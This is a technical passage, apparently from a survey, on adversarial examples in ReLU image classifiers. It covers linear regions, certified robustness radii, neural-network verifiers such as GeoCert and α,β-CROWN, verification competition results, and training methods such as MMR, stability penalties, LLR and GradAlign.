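Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for random networks with a fixed number of layers, a gradient step of relative length about 1/√d usually changes the sign of the output. The proof requires widths far beyond those used in practice: the width of the narrowest layer must exceed a constant multiple of (log w)^(240h), where w is the width of the widest layer and h is the number of hidden layers. The theorem therefore describes a limit of very wide networks, and the evidence for networks of realistic size is experimental. If the depth of a random network instead grows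 as a suitable power of d, the output becomes almost constant, and there may be no adversarial examples.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that in sufficiently wide random networks without biases, the steepest slope anywhere in the input space is about √(d × ln(eL)), up to a constant factor, where L is the number of hidden layers and e ≈ 2.718. In these networks, the slope at a typical input is about √d. For ten hidden layers, the logarithm adds a factor of only about 1.8, so even the steepest regions are not much steeper than typical ones. An attacker therefore cannot gain much by searching for an unusually steep region, although the result covers only the gradient's length, not its direction.

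### Do trained networks keep the same weakness?

Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the cancellations in the random case may no longer occur. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with 100 neurons per hidden layer. The images had length 28, and for most of them gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. This distance agrees with their theorem, but they did not test whether the networks were close to linear.

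Most theorems about trained networks concern a single hidden layer and special data. Vardi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training indefinitely on inputs nearly at right angles to one another leads to a network with small adversarial perturbations at every training input, according to *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023). The result applies only when the number of training inputs is limited, and it does not cover new inputs.

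Melamed and colleagues instead assume that all the data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace of the input space. They train only the first layer. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to a neuron's weights, so it cannot change the part of those weights perpendicular to the subspace. That part therefore keeps its random initial values, and the network can have a steep slope along directions where the data do not vary.

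If the data leave ℓ of the d directions unused and k of the m hidden neurons are active, the slope off the sheet is at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

with high probability. With half the neurons active and half the directions unused, this is about 0.35. For comparison, the typical slope in the random network above was 0.7.

A steep slope at a point does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the function could level off. Melamed and colleagues choose a perturbation that prevents this. If the output is positive, their perturbation raises the z of every neuron that lowers the output and does not raise the z of any neuron that increases it. The neurons that lower the output and were already active keep lowering it in proportion to the perturbation. Crossing a boundary can only switch on a neuron that lowers the output or switch off one that increases it, so the effect holds however many boundaries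 the perturbation crosses. The same direction works for many inputs.

The guarantee applies only when the unused directions greatly outnumber the hidden neurons. With 3,072 inputs, the stated condition allows at most eight hidden neurons, even if the data occupy very little of the input space. Real images also don't lie exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace, although 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining one possible cause of adversarial examples than for predicting how image classifiers behave.

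Two changes to training can reduce this cause without making the network less linear. Starting with smaller weights leaves smaller random values in the unused directions, and sufficiently strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, shrinks those values. Melamed and colleagues show that both methods can make their networks more robust to perturbations off the sheet.

### Within one region or across many?

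The effect of a perturbation depends on how the output behaves over the perturbation's full length, however many regions it crosses. In the random network, a perturbation of the relevant length crosses about 1,150 boundaries, yet a single gradient still predicts the outcome. Every ReLU network is linear within each region, whether or not it is robust, so this property cannot explain why some networks are more vulnerable than others.

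Direct measurements on trained networks suggest that robust models, at least, are approximately linear across many regions. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares the outputs of robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench with a linear prediction. The departures from that prediction were small over parts of an adversarial step but accumulated over the whole step. The networks were less linear in adversarial directions than in others, which agrees with the region counts on CIFAR-10. The average departure was nearly the same on both datasets, although ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many values.

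These classifiers had been trained for robustness, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that such training often leaves fewer regions along a line. We therefore cannot conclude from these measurements that ordinary networks are equally close to linear. A similar test on ordinary networks would compare the change in score along each adversarial path with the change that the original gradient predicts. The 250% figure is the error in the gradient, so it does not measure the difference between these two changes.

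Even where a network is nearly linear, its linearity only partly explains its adversarial examples. The distance to an adversarial example depends on the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, where f(x) is the gap between the scores, so a network is vulnerable when its slope is steep compared with that gap. A linear function with a small slope and a large gap is therefore robust. Near-linearity does explain why a single step finds the adversarial example.

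Making a network less linear therefore does not necessarily protect it. Bubeck and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on single-step attacks made networks fairly resistant to those attacks, but attacks with several steps still succeeded. In such a network, the gradient at the original input is no longer enough to find an adversarial example, but an attacker who recomputes the gradient after each step can still find a nearby input that the network assigns to another class.

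## What does the distance to the edge of a region guarantee?

The linear region around an input can be used to certify the network's robustness at that input, because the distance from a point to the decision boundary of an affine function has a simple formula. Croce and colleagues used this formula to certify a radius around any input, given only the affine functions of its region.

### Distances to a hyperplane

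Suppose an input x lies off the hyperplane w·z + b = 0. A perturbation δ reaches the hyperplane only if w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

A perturbation must have an l_p norm of at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q to reach the hyperplane, and one of exactly this size reaches it if it points in the right direction. Here ‖·‖_q is the dual norm of ‖·‖_p. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of l∞ is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. The most efficient l∞ perturbation is an FGSM step, which changes every input by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight.

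The region radius d_B is the distance from x to the nearest neuron's hyperplane. On the region, the z of hidden neuron j is an affine function vⱼ·x + aⱼ, so

d_B(x) = min over all hidden neurons j of |vⱼ·x + aⱼ| / ‖vⱼ‖_q.

For a first-layer neuron, vⱼ is the neuron's own weight vector. For a deeper neuron, it is a row of a product such as W₂D₁W₁, which measures how the network's input affects z.

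The formula includes neurons whose hyperplanes lie entirely outside the region. These neurons don't change the result, because the shortest path to such a hyperplane first crosses a boundary of the region that is at least as close.

The local decision distance d_D is the distance to the decision boundary of the region's affine function. If the network predicts class c, and V_s is the row of V for class s, then

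d_D(x) = min over s ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖V_c − V_s‖_q.

For a network with one output whose sign decides the class, this is |f(x)| / ‖V‖_q.

### The theorem and its proof

Every perturbation smaller than d_B keeps the input inside its region, where the affine function and the network agree. Two cases follow.

- If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is exactly the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The nearest point on the affine function's decision boundary lies in the region, so it is also on the network's decision boundary. Any smaller perturbation stays in the region too, and does not reach that boundary.
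- If d_B < d_D, no perturbation smaller than d_B changes the class, because none of them leaves the region or reaches the decision boundary inside it. The smallest adversarial perturbation may be much larger than d_B.

A perturbation smaller than both distances therefore never changes the predicted class. The table gives l2 distances for four inputs to the four-region network, where f = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5 and the region boundaries are x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂.

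| Input | d_B | d_D | Certified radius | True distance to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.6) | 0.424 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.141 | 0.285 | 0.141 | 0.285 |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.071 | 0.424 | 0.071 | 0.816 |
| (0.4, 0.45) | 0.035 | infinite | 0.035 | 0.212 |

At (1.2, 0.6), both neurons are active and f = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5 = 0.1. The coefficient vector has length √10, so d_D = 0.1/√10 = 0.032. The nearest region boundary, x₁ = x₂, is farther away, at 0.6/√2 = 0.424, so d_D is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary moves the point to (1.21, 0.57), where f = 0.

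The input (1, 0.8) is in the same region, with f = 0.9 and d_D = 0.9/√10 = 0.285. But the region's boundary x₁ = x₂ is only 0.2/√2 = 0.141 away, so the theorem certifies only that distance. The true distance to the decision boundary is still 0.285, because f = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 in the neighbouring region and is positive throughout it. The theorem cannot establish this because it covers only one region.

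The last two rows show why d_D on its own guarantees nothing. At (0.1, 1), d_D is about half the true distance. At (0.4, 0.45), the affine function is constant, so it has no decision boundary and d_D is infinite, even though the class changes 0.212 away.

### How often is the answer exact?

The exact case requires the decision boundary to be closer than the boundary of every hidden neuron, which almost never happens with ordinary training. For networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, Croce and colleagues found it for 0.02% of MNIST test images (two of 10,000), 0.37% of Fashion-MNIST images and 1.12% of German traffic signs, measuring distances in l2. With the same number of neurons in ten layers, the traffic-sign figure fell to 0.14%, and for a small convolutional network it was zero on all three datasets. They also developed a training method that increases the distances to both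 kinds of boundary, which greatly raises some of these figures.

The remaining inputs get only the lower bound d_B, which Croce and colleagues describe as too small to be meaningful for ordinary networks. The bound is easy to improve somewhat, because an attacker must keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Taking this limit into account increased the certified distances by 20% on average.

Looking past the first boundary gives a larger improvement. Croce and colleagues flip the state of the neuron that switches there, compute the affine function on the other side, and check whether its decision boundary is closer. If not, the certified radius grows to the distance of the next boundary. At (1, 0.8), one such step gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, 0.285, because the region beyond x₁ = x₂ contains no decision boundary and the next region boundary is 0.566 away.

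They checked at most five neighbouring regions per input. Checking them raised the average certified l2 radius from 0.22 to 0.29 on an MNIST network trained to have larger regions. Wong and Kolter's method, which bounds the network's outputs over the whole ball of perturbations at once, certified 0.69 on the same network. Most of the radius certified by this method therefore lay beyond the first few regions.

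### Searching outwards until the decision boundary

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, continue the search until the answer is exact. Their algorithm, GeoCert, explores regions in order of distance:

1. Start with the region that contains the input. Compute the distance to each of its walls, including any part of the decision boundary inside it, and put the walls in a queue.
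2. Take the nearest wall from the queue. If it belongs to the decision boundary, stop, because its distance is the answer.
3. Otherwise, enter the region on the other side, add its walls to the queue, and return to step 2.

A straight line from the input to any point on the decision boundary that the search has not reached must leave the explored regions through a wall that is still in the queue. That wall is no further away than the point, so the smallest distance in the queue is always a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The bound is exact when the nearest wall in the queue is itself part of the decision boundary.

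The search also relies on Jordan and colleagues' proof that neighbouring regions of a ReLU network always meet along a complete face of each. For almost all weights, switching one neuron between active and inactive then gives the next region, as in Gaines and Bi's search.

Each wall is only a piece of a hyperplane, so the simple distance formula may measure the distance to a point outside the wall. Finding the true distance takes a linear program for l∞ or a quadratic program for l2. GeoCert avoids many of these calculations by first running an attack, then ignoring walls farther away than the adversarial example it found. It can also use an upper bound on how fast the network's scores change. If the gap between two scores is large at a wall, this bound implies that the decision boundary is some distance beyond it, so the search can postpone that direction.

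Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on two networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, one with 70 hidden neurons and one with 40. GeoCert found the exact l2 distance in an average of 4.8 seconds per image on the first network and 21.9 seconds on the second. Mixed-integer programming, an older exact method, took 4.0 and 5.8 seconds. A method that gives only a lower bound took about a hundredth of a second, but its l2 and l∞ bounds were 17–29% too low.

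GeoCert is most advantageous when there is too little time to finish, because it has a valid lower bound at every step. With five minutes per image on a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, it certified larger radii than mixed-integer programming on every image tested. However, part of the gap arose because mixed-integer programming tested only a few fixed radii, such as 1 and 2.

Exact distances can also show how much an attack overestimates the smallest adversarial perturbation. Croce and colleagues applied their theorem to a traffic-sign network trained to have larger regions, and found the exact minimum l2 perturbation for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method for finding small l2 perturbations, returned a perturbation at least 10% larger than necessary for 2,330 images. In the worst case, it was more than three times the necessary size.

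### Splitting neurons instead of listing regions

A search through regions becomes impractical when many boundaries pass close to the input. If the network has at least 30 inputs and the boundaries of 30 first-layer neurons cross at one point within the perturbation radius, about a billion regions normally meet at that point. GeoCert in its basic form must search every region closer than the nearest adversarial example.

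Most current verifiers check only whether the class stays the same everywhere within a given radius ε. They first calculate a range for each neuron's z over all allowed perturbations. A neuron is stable if its range lies entirely on one side of zero and unstable if the range contains zero. Only unstable neurons can switch within the radius, so only they can create region boundaries there.

Within an l∞ radius of 0.2 around the earlier input (1, 0.8), z lies between 0.4 and 1.2 for h₁, so this neuron is stable. For h₂, z lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so it is unstable. The crudest lower bound on f uses the worst value of each neuron separately, which gives 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.3. Because this is negative, it does not prove that the class stays positive.

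The verifier can now split the problem into two cases:

- If h₂ is inactive, f = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.9 within the radius.
- If h₂ is active, f = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1.

Both values are positive, so the prediction is robust at this radius. The theorem about a single region certifies only 0.1 in l∞, because d_B = 0.2/2.

A better bound would have avoided the split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual one. If a ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, its output lies below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and above a line αz, where the verifier may choose any α from 0 to 1. For h₂, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.15. Substituting this line gives f ≥ −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 0.8, which is at least 0.1 within the radius.

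In a larger network, these errors add up from layer to layer. Stable neurons contribute none, because they are already linear. The verifier therefore computes a bound, splits an unstable neuron if the bound is too weak, and repeats this for each of the two resulting cases. This procedure, called branch and bound, stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Each case fixes only some of the neurons, so a single bound can cover an enormous number of regions.

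Fixing a neuron's state is not always enough to tighten the bound. If h₂ is active, then x₁ must be greater than x₂, but a method that bounds each neuron separately does not use this condition. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the β-CROWN method solves this by including such conditions when it calculates the bounds.

### Why unstable neurons make verification slow

Each split can double the number of cases. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the worst case as 2^s for s neurons that need splitting, and argues that good competition results do not remove this exponential growth. Mixed-integer programming has a similar difficulty. It gives each neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, and solves for all of them together. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that stable neurons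 need no such variable, and that the run time typically grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Croce and colleagues saw the effect on an ordinary convolutional network for MNIST. With a limit of two minutes per image, mixed-integer programming took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images. It took between 35 and 79 minutes on versions of the network trained to have larger regions.

Faster algorithms help only so far, because each split can double the number of cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses the conditions from earlier splits to shrink the set of inputs that remain to be checked. On some problems, this removed 96% of the cases, a 25-fold reduction that five more splits can cancel. The paper mentions networks with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, which have too many combinations of active and inactive neurons for anyone to examine them all. Verification succeeds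 on such networks only if the bounds settle most cases after a few splits.

The number of unstable neurons also depends on how a network represents its function. A neuron that is always active outputs z, and for any constant c,

z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z).

Replacing the neuron with this pair leaves the network's output unchanged for every input in question. But if c lies within the range of z, both new neurons are unstable. Choosing c close to the value of z at a particular input also makes d_B arbitrarily small without moving the decision boundary, so a small d_B is not evidence that an input is vulnerable.

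The verification competition includes a benchmark based on the same principle. A program called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same, which makes the same property harder to verify. The benchmark contains both original and rewritten networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two best tools still solved all 120 problems, while a third, PyRAT, solved 94.

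### What can verifiers handle now?

The competition runs all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool solves a problem if it proves the property or finds a counterexample within the time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first of the seven tools in the final ranking. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and now includes the method of Zhou and colleagues.

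It won again in 2026, when 13 tools competed. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. A deliberately simple program that runs an attack and then computes bounds, without any splitting, solved 1,551. The table shows the best result on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Networks | Problems solved by the best tool |
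|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 |
| Difficult cases from certified training | Convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 38 of 60 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 problems range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and a change to one pixel probably leaves most neurons stable. The success rates are also not robustness rates, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, had removed the images that a fast method could already verify. The networks had been trained with that same method, which made them unusually easy to certify.

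The last benchmark comes from a larger experiment on six networks trained to make their robustness provable. For each network, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. It ran out of time on 5% of the images overall, but on 14.3% for one CIFAR-10 network. At ε = 2/255, that network was provably correct on 60.3% of the images, and a narrower network was provably correct on 66.0%, with 6.6% undecided. The true figures could be as high as 74.6% and 72.6%, so we can't tell from this experiment which network is more robust.

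The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is much wider at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. The best of these networks had a certified accuracy of 35.5%, while the top RobustBench entry, a different network, has about twice that accuracy under attack.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 received a penalty for at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, although α,β-CROWN received only one. Incorrect proofs are harder to detect because only a valid counterexample can settle a disagreement between tools. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed most cases with known adversarial examples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is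 to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

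## Does training a network to have larger regions make it more robust?

In an ordinary network, the linear region around an input certifies robustness only within a tiny radius, but training can enlarge that radius. Croce and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that pushes region boundaries and the decision boundary away from the training inputs, and their networks had much stronger robustness guarantees. Stronger guarantees may mean that a network is more robust, or only that its robustness is easier to prove.

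### A penalty on short distances

Croce and colleagues call their penalty the maximum margin regularizer (MMR). For a training input x, it is

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D).

The first term depends on the region radius d_B, the distance from x to the nearest region boundary. This term equals 1 when x lies on a boundary, shrinks as the distance grows, and reaches zero at the target distance γ_B. The second term has the same form, but uses the local decision distance d_D and the target γ_D. d_D is negative if the network misclassifies x, so the second term is greater than 1 for every misclassified input.

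The four-region network shows why the penalty needs both terms. Suppose both targets are 0.3 in l2. At (1.2, 0.6), the nearest region boundary is 0.424 away, so the first term is zero, but the decision boundary is 0.032 away, so the second term is 0.89. At (0.4, 0.45), the network is constant on its region, so d_D is infinite and the second term is zero, even though the class changes 0.212 away. Only the first term penalizes this input, and it equals 0.88 because a region boundary is 0.035 away.

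In practice, Croce and colleagues average each term over several nearby hyperplanes instead of using only the nearest. For region boundaries, they start with the nearest 10% of the hidden neurons' hyperplanes and reduce this to 2% during training, so each update moves many boundaries at once. They add the penalty, weighted by λ, to the usual classification loss. The best target distances were usually 1.5 to 2 times the perturbation radius they planned to test.

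### What the larger regions made provable

The table shows results for a small convolutional network with l∞ perturbations. Each cell gives the error on ordinary test images, followed by lower and upper bounds on the error under the worst allowed perturbations. The lower bound comes from attacks and the upper bound from verification. The last row is for Wong and Kolter's training method, which minimises a provable upper bound on the loss.

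| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Traffic signs, ε = 4/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9%; 74.0–100% | 9.5%; 96.0–100% | 7.1%; 63.0–99.5% | 24.6%; 91.0–100% |
| Adversarial | 0.8%; 3.0–100% | 11.5%; 21.5–73.0% | 6.8%; 29.5–81.0% | 27.0%; 52.5–88.5% |
| MMR | 1.7%; 6.0% | 14.5%; 33.2–33.6% | 13.3%; 49.5–49.6% | 34.6%; 57.5–61.0% |
| MMR and adversarial | 1.2%; 3.6% | 14.5%; 26.6–30.7% | 14.9%; 38.3–38.4% | 35.4%; 47.9–54.2% |
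| Wong and Kolter | 1.3%; 4.4% | 21.7%; 32.4% | 15.6%; 36.1–36.6% | 38.9%; 46.6–48.0% |

On all four datasets, the highest possible error of the MMR network is below the lowest possible error of the ordinary network. MMR therefore made these networks more robust, not just easier to verify. But it also raised their error on ordinary images, nearly doubling it on traffic signs.

The comparison with adversarial training is less clear. On MNIST, verification showed that the MMR network's error was exactly 6.0% but gave no guarantee for the adversarially trained network. However, attacks fooled the adversarially trained network on only 3.0% of the images, so it may be the more robust of the two. On every dataset, the ranges of possible error for the two methods overlap, and attacks found more errors in the MMR network. Combining the methods reduced the proven MNIST error to 3.6%. The network trained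 only adversarially cannot be much more robust than that, since its error is at least 3.0%.

MMR training also cut the mixed-integer solver's time on MNIST from almost 2,000 minutes to between 35 and 79, and the solver settled at least 99.3% of the images. Raising λ to 2 improved both verification speed and robustness, but raising it to 3 worsened both.

### Dropping the region term

MMR moves the decision boundary as well as the region boundaries, so its success does not show that larger regions helped. To test this, Croce and colleagues trained fully connected networks with only MMR's second term, which does not constrain the region boundaries. The table gives the average l2 distance to the decision boundary as a range, from a proven lower bound to the size of the perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack found.

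| Dataset and hidden layers | Both terms | Decision term only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer | 0.69–1.69 | 0.35–1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 0.48–1.48 | 0.20–1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 layer | 0.69–0.69 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 layers | 0.64–0.67 | 0.12–0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 layer | 0.50–0.85 | 0.31–1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 layers | 0.68–1.18 | 0.13–1.15 |

Without the region term, the proven distances fell by 30% to 81%. The distances found by the attack were larger with both terms in three cases, smaller in two and equal in one. In most of these networks, then, the clearest benefit of the region term was that it increased the distance that could be proven.

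Traffic signs are an exception. Even the proven distance with both terms exceeds the largest possible average without the region term, so the version with larger regions was more robust. MMR also enlarged the regions most, relative to the decision boundary, on this dataset. With one hidden layer, the share of images whose own region gives an exact distance rose from 1.12% to almost 100%. On MNIST it rose only from 0.02% to 0.20%.

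For the one-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 1.30 without the region term and 0.85 with it, so the term may have reduced robustness. But the attack sometimes misses much smaller perturbations, and it may miss more of them in a network with small regions. The two versions also had somewhat different test errors, so even if the difference in robustness is real, it might have another cause.

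### Training neurons to be stable

Unstable neurons make verification slow. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, penalise them directly. For each neuron, they calculate a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its z over all allowed perturbations, then add

−tanh(1 + l × u)

to the training loss. The penalty is low for a stable neuron, where l and u have the same sign, and higher for an unstable one. The limits are quick to calculate but too wide, so the method also penalises some neurons that are in fact stable.

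On one MNIST network, a strong version of this penalty removed 84% of the unstable neurons and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. Xiao and colleagues used milder versions for their main comparison, in which all the networks had adversarial training and some simplification of their weights. The arrows show the effect of adding the stability penalty.

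| Dataset and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 95.12% → 95.13% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 91.64% → 92.05% | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 51.58% → 49.92% | 45.53% → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 31.28% → 26.78% | 7.09% → 20.27% |

On MNIST, accuracy under attack hardly changed, while proven accuracy rose. The penalty mostly let the verifier finish within its two-minute limit for more images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, proven accuracy nearly tripled, but accuracy under attack fell by 4.5 points and ordinary accuracy by about 10 points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than their method allows.

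Simplifying the weights had an even greater effect on proofs. When the network had only adversarial training, the verifier proved robustness for 19% of a sample of MNIST images, given an hour per image. After Xiao and colleagues also encouraged small weights and set the smallest to zero, the verifier proved robustness for 89% of the test images, given only two minutes per image. A network's proven accuracy therefore depends heavily on how easy the network is to analyse.

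### Large regions with steep slopes

A linear classifier has the largest possible region, since one affine function covers the whole input space, yet FGSM fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier on almost every image. An input in a large region may still have an adversarial example close to it if the gradient is steep.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, make the same distinction. They enlarge regions to make gradients more stable, mainly because an unstable gradient is a poor explanation of a prediction. They note that a stable gradient can be large or small, and that a large gradient makes an adversarial example easier to find whether or not the gradient is stable.

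The region radius in l2 is the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over the hidden neurons, where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the input. Maximising it directly is difficult, because it changes abruptly and can grow without limit. Lee and colleagues instead add the average of

‖∇z‖² + C × max(0, 1 − |z|)

over the hidden neurons to the training loss, with a weight λ. The first part keeps each neuron's gradient small, and the second pushes |z| up to at least 1. Calculating the gradients for thousands of neurons would be slow, so they estimate the first part from a random sample of input values. On MNIST, training with a sample of three pixels took a little over twice as long as ordinary training and gave comparable results.

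The median region radius on MNIST rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.0297 with a loss of one percentage point. These are large relative gains, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest median is about a tenth of the l2 radius of 0.3 that Croce and colleagues used for MNIST. Most perturbations of that size would still leave the region.

Few images shared a region even after this training. The 10,000 test images fell into 10,000 regions in the ordinarily trained network, 9,986 in the network trained with the penalty that matched its accuracy, and 8,523 in the less accurate one. Some regions in the less accurate network contained similar-looking images of different digits, such as 1s and 7s.

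The method also enlarged regions in a recurrent network that identified speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. Their radii were about 4 times larger at equal accuracy and about 20 times larger when accuracy was one point lower. The gain was much smaller in an 18-layer residual network that sorted photographs into 256 classes. Calculating region radii for inputs with about 270,000 values would have taken too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed under random perturbations. The method reduced the median change by only 6%, but it reduced the largest change by 28%.

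The networks trained with a penalty to enlarge their regions were not tested with adversarial attacks. Even if such a test showed an improvement, larger regions might not be the cause, because the penalty also shrinks the neurons' gradients. Small gradients in the hidden layers tend to reduce the slope of the output, which can improve robustness regardless of how large the regions are.

### Penalising curvature instead of boundaries

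A network can also be nearly linear across many small regions. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, therefore measure how far the loss ℓ departs from a linear prediction anywhere within the perturbation radius:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

This γ is unrelated to the target distances in MMR. For any allowed perturbation δ, the change in the loss satisfies

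|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The first term on the right is the change that the gradient predicts, and the second is the greatest possible error in that prediction. If both are small, no allowed perturbation can raise the loss much. The paper's training method, local linearity regularization (LLR), penalises both. It uses a few gradient steps to search for the perturbation where the linear prediction is worst. The search can miss that perturbation, so LLR does not prove that the network is robust.

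In some of the LLR experiments, penalising γ alone was enough. This is consistent with the example of the linear classifier because LLR measures the linearity of the loss, not of the network, and the usual classification loss is curved even when the scores are linear. Suppose a linear classifier has a score gap of 2 in favour of the correct class, and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−gap)). If a perturbation reduces the gap by 4, the loss exceeds the linear prediction by 1.52. If the classifier is ten times less steep but starts with the same gap, the same perturbation reduces the gap by 0.4, and the error is only 0.009. γ therefore differs between the two classifiers even though each has a single region.

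On ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, Qin and colleagues measured 47.0% accuracy under attack with LLR and 39.7% with adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, because LLR needed two gradient steps per update instead of 30. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best network reached 52.81% under their strongest attack, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training. On ImageNet at the much larger radius of 16/255, LLR gave no improvement, and every method they tested scored below 8%.

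Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + e^z), because their penalty needs a smooth loss. The resulting networks have no linear regions. Qin and colleagues also used two other methods to train networks with each function on the same CIFAR-10 architecture. Switching from ReLU to softplus raised accuracy under attack by 2.9 points for adversarial training and lowered it by 0.3 points for TRADES, a related method. Evidently, a network doesn't need large linear regions, or any, to be robust.

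### Why single-step training suddenly fails

Adversarial training with FGSM takes much less computation than with PGD, but it can fail abruptly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the 23rd pass over the data, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, which is a form of gradient masking.

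At the same time, the network stopped being nearly linear around the images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the loss gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point within the perturbation radius. The average cosine of the angle between them fell from 0.95 to 0.05 (1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). FGSM could therefore no longer rely on a single gradient.

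They traced the failure to neurons switching on in a small network with one convolutional layer. The layer had four filters, each of which applies the same weights to every patch of the image. During FGSM training, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. It was inactive for most patches of an unchanged image, but a little random noise activated it for nearly half of them. Setting this filter to zero raised the average cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

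To see how switching lowers the cosine, suppose the output depends only on this filter and gives every patch equal weight. If one patch activates the filter in the original image, and that patch and 48 others activate it after the noise is added, the cosine is 1/√(1 × 49), or about 0.14. The noise has moved the image across 48 region boundaries, and each crossing has changed the gradient. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters that caused the failure.

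Their remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the cosine to the training loss. It prevented the failure at every radius they tested, up to 32/255, although training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. GradAlign keeps the gradient's direction stable but ignores its length, so it doesn't penalise a steep slope. It helps by making FGSM accurate enough for adversarial training to work. Stable gradients alone don't make a network robust. An untrained ResNet-18 already had an average cosine of 0.85, and random networks can be nearly linear and still have adversarial examples very close to their inputs.

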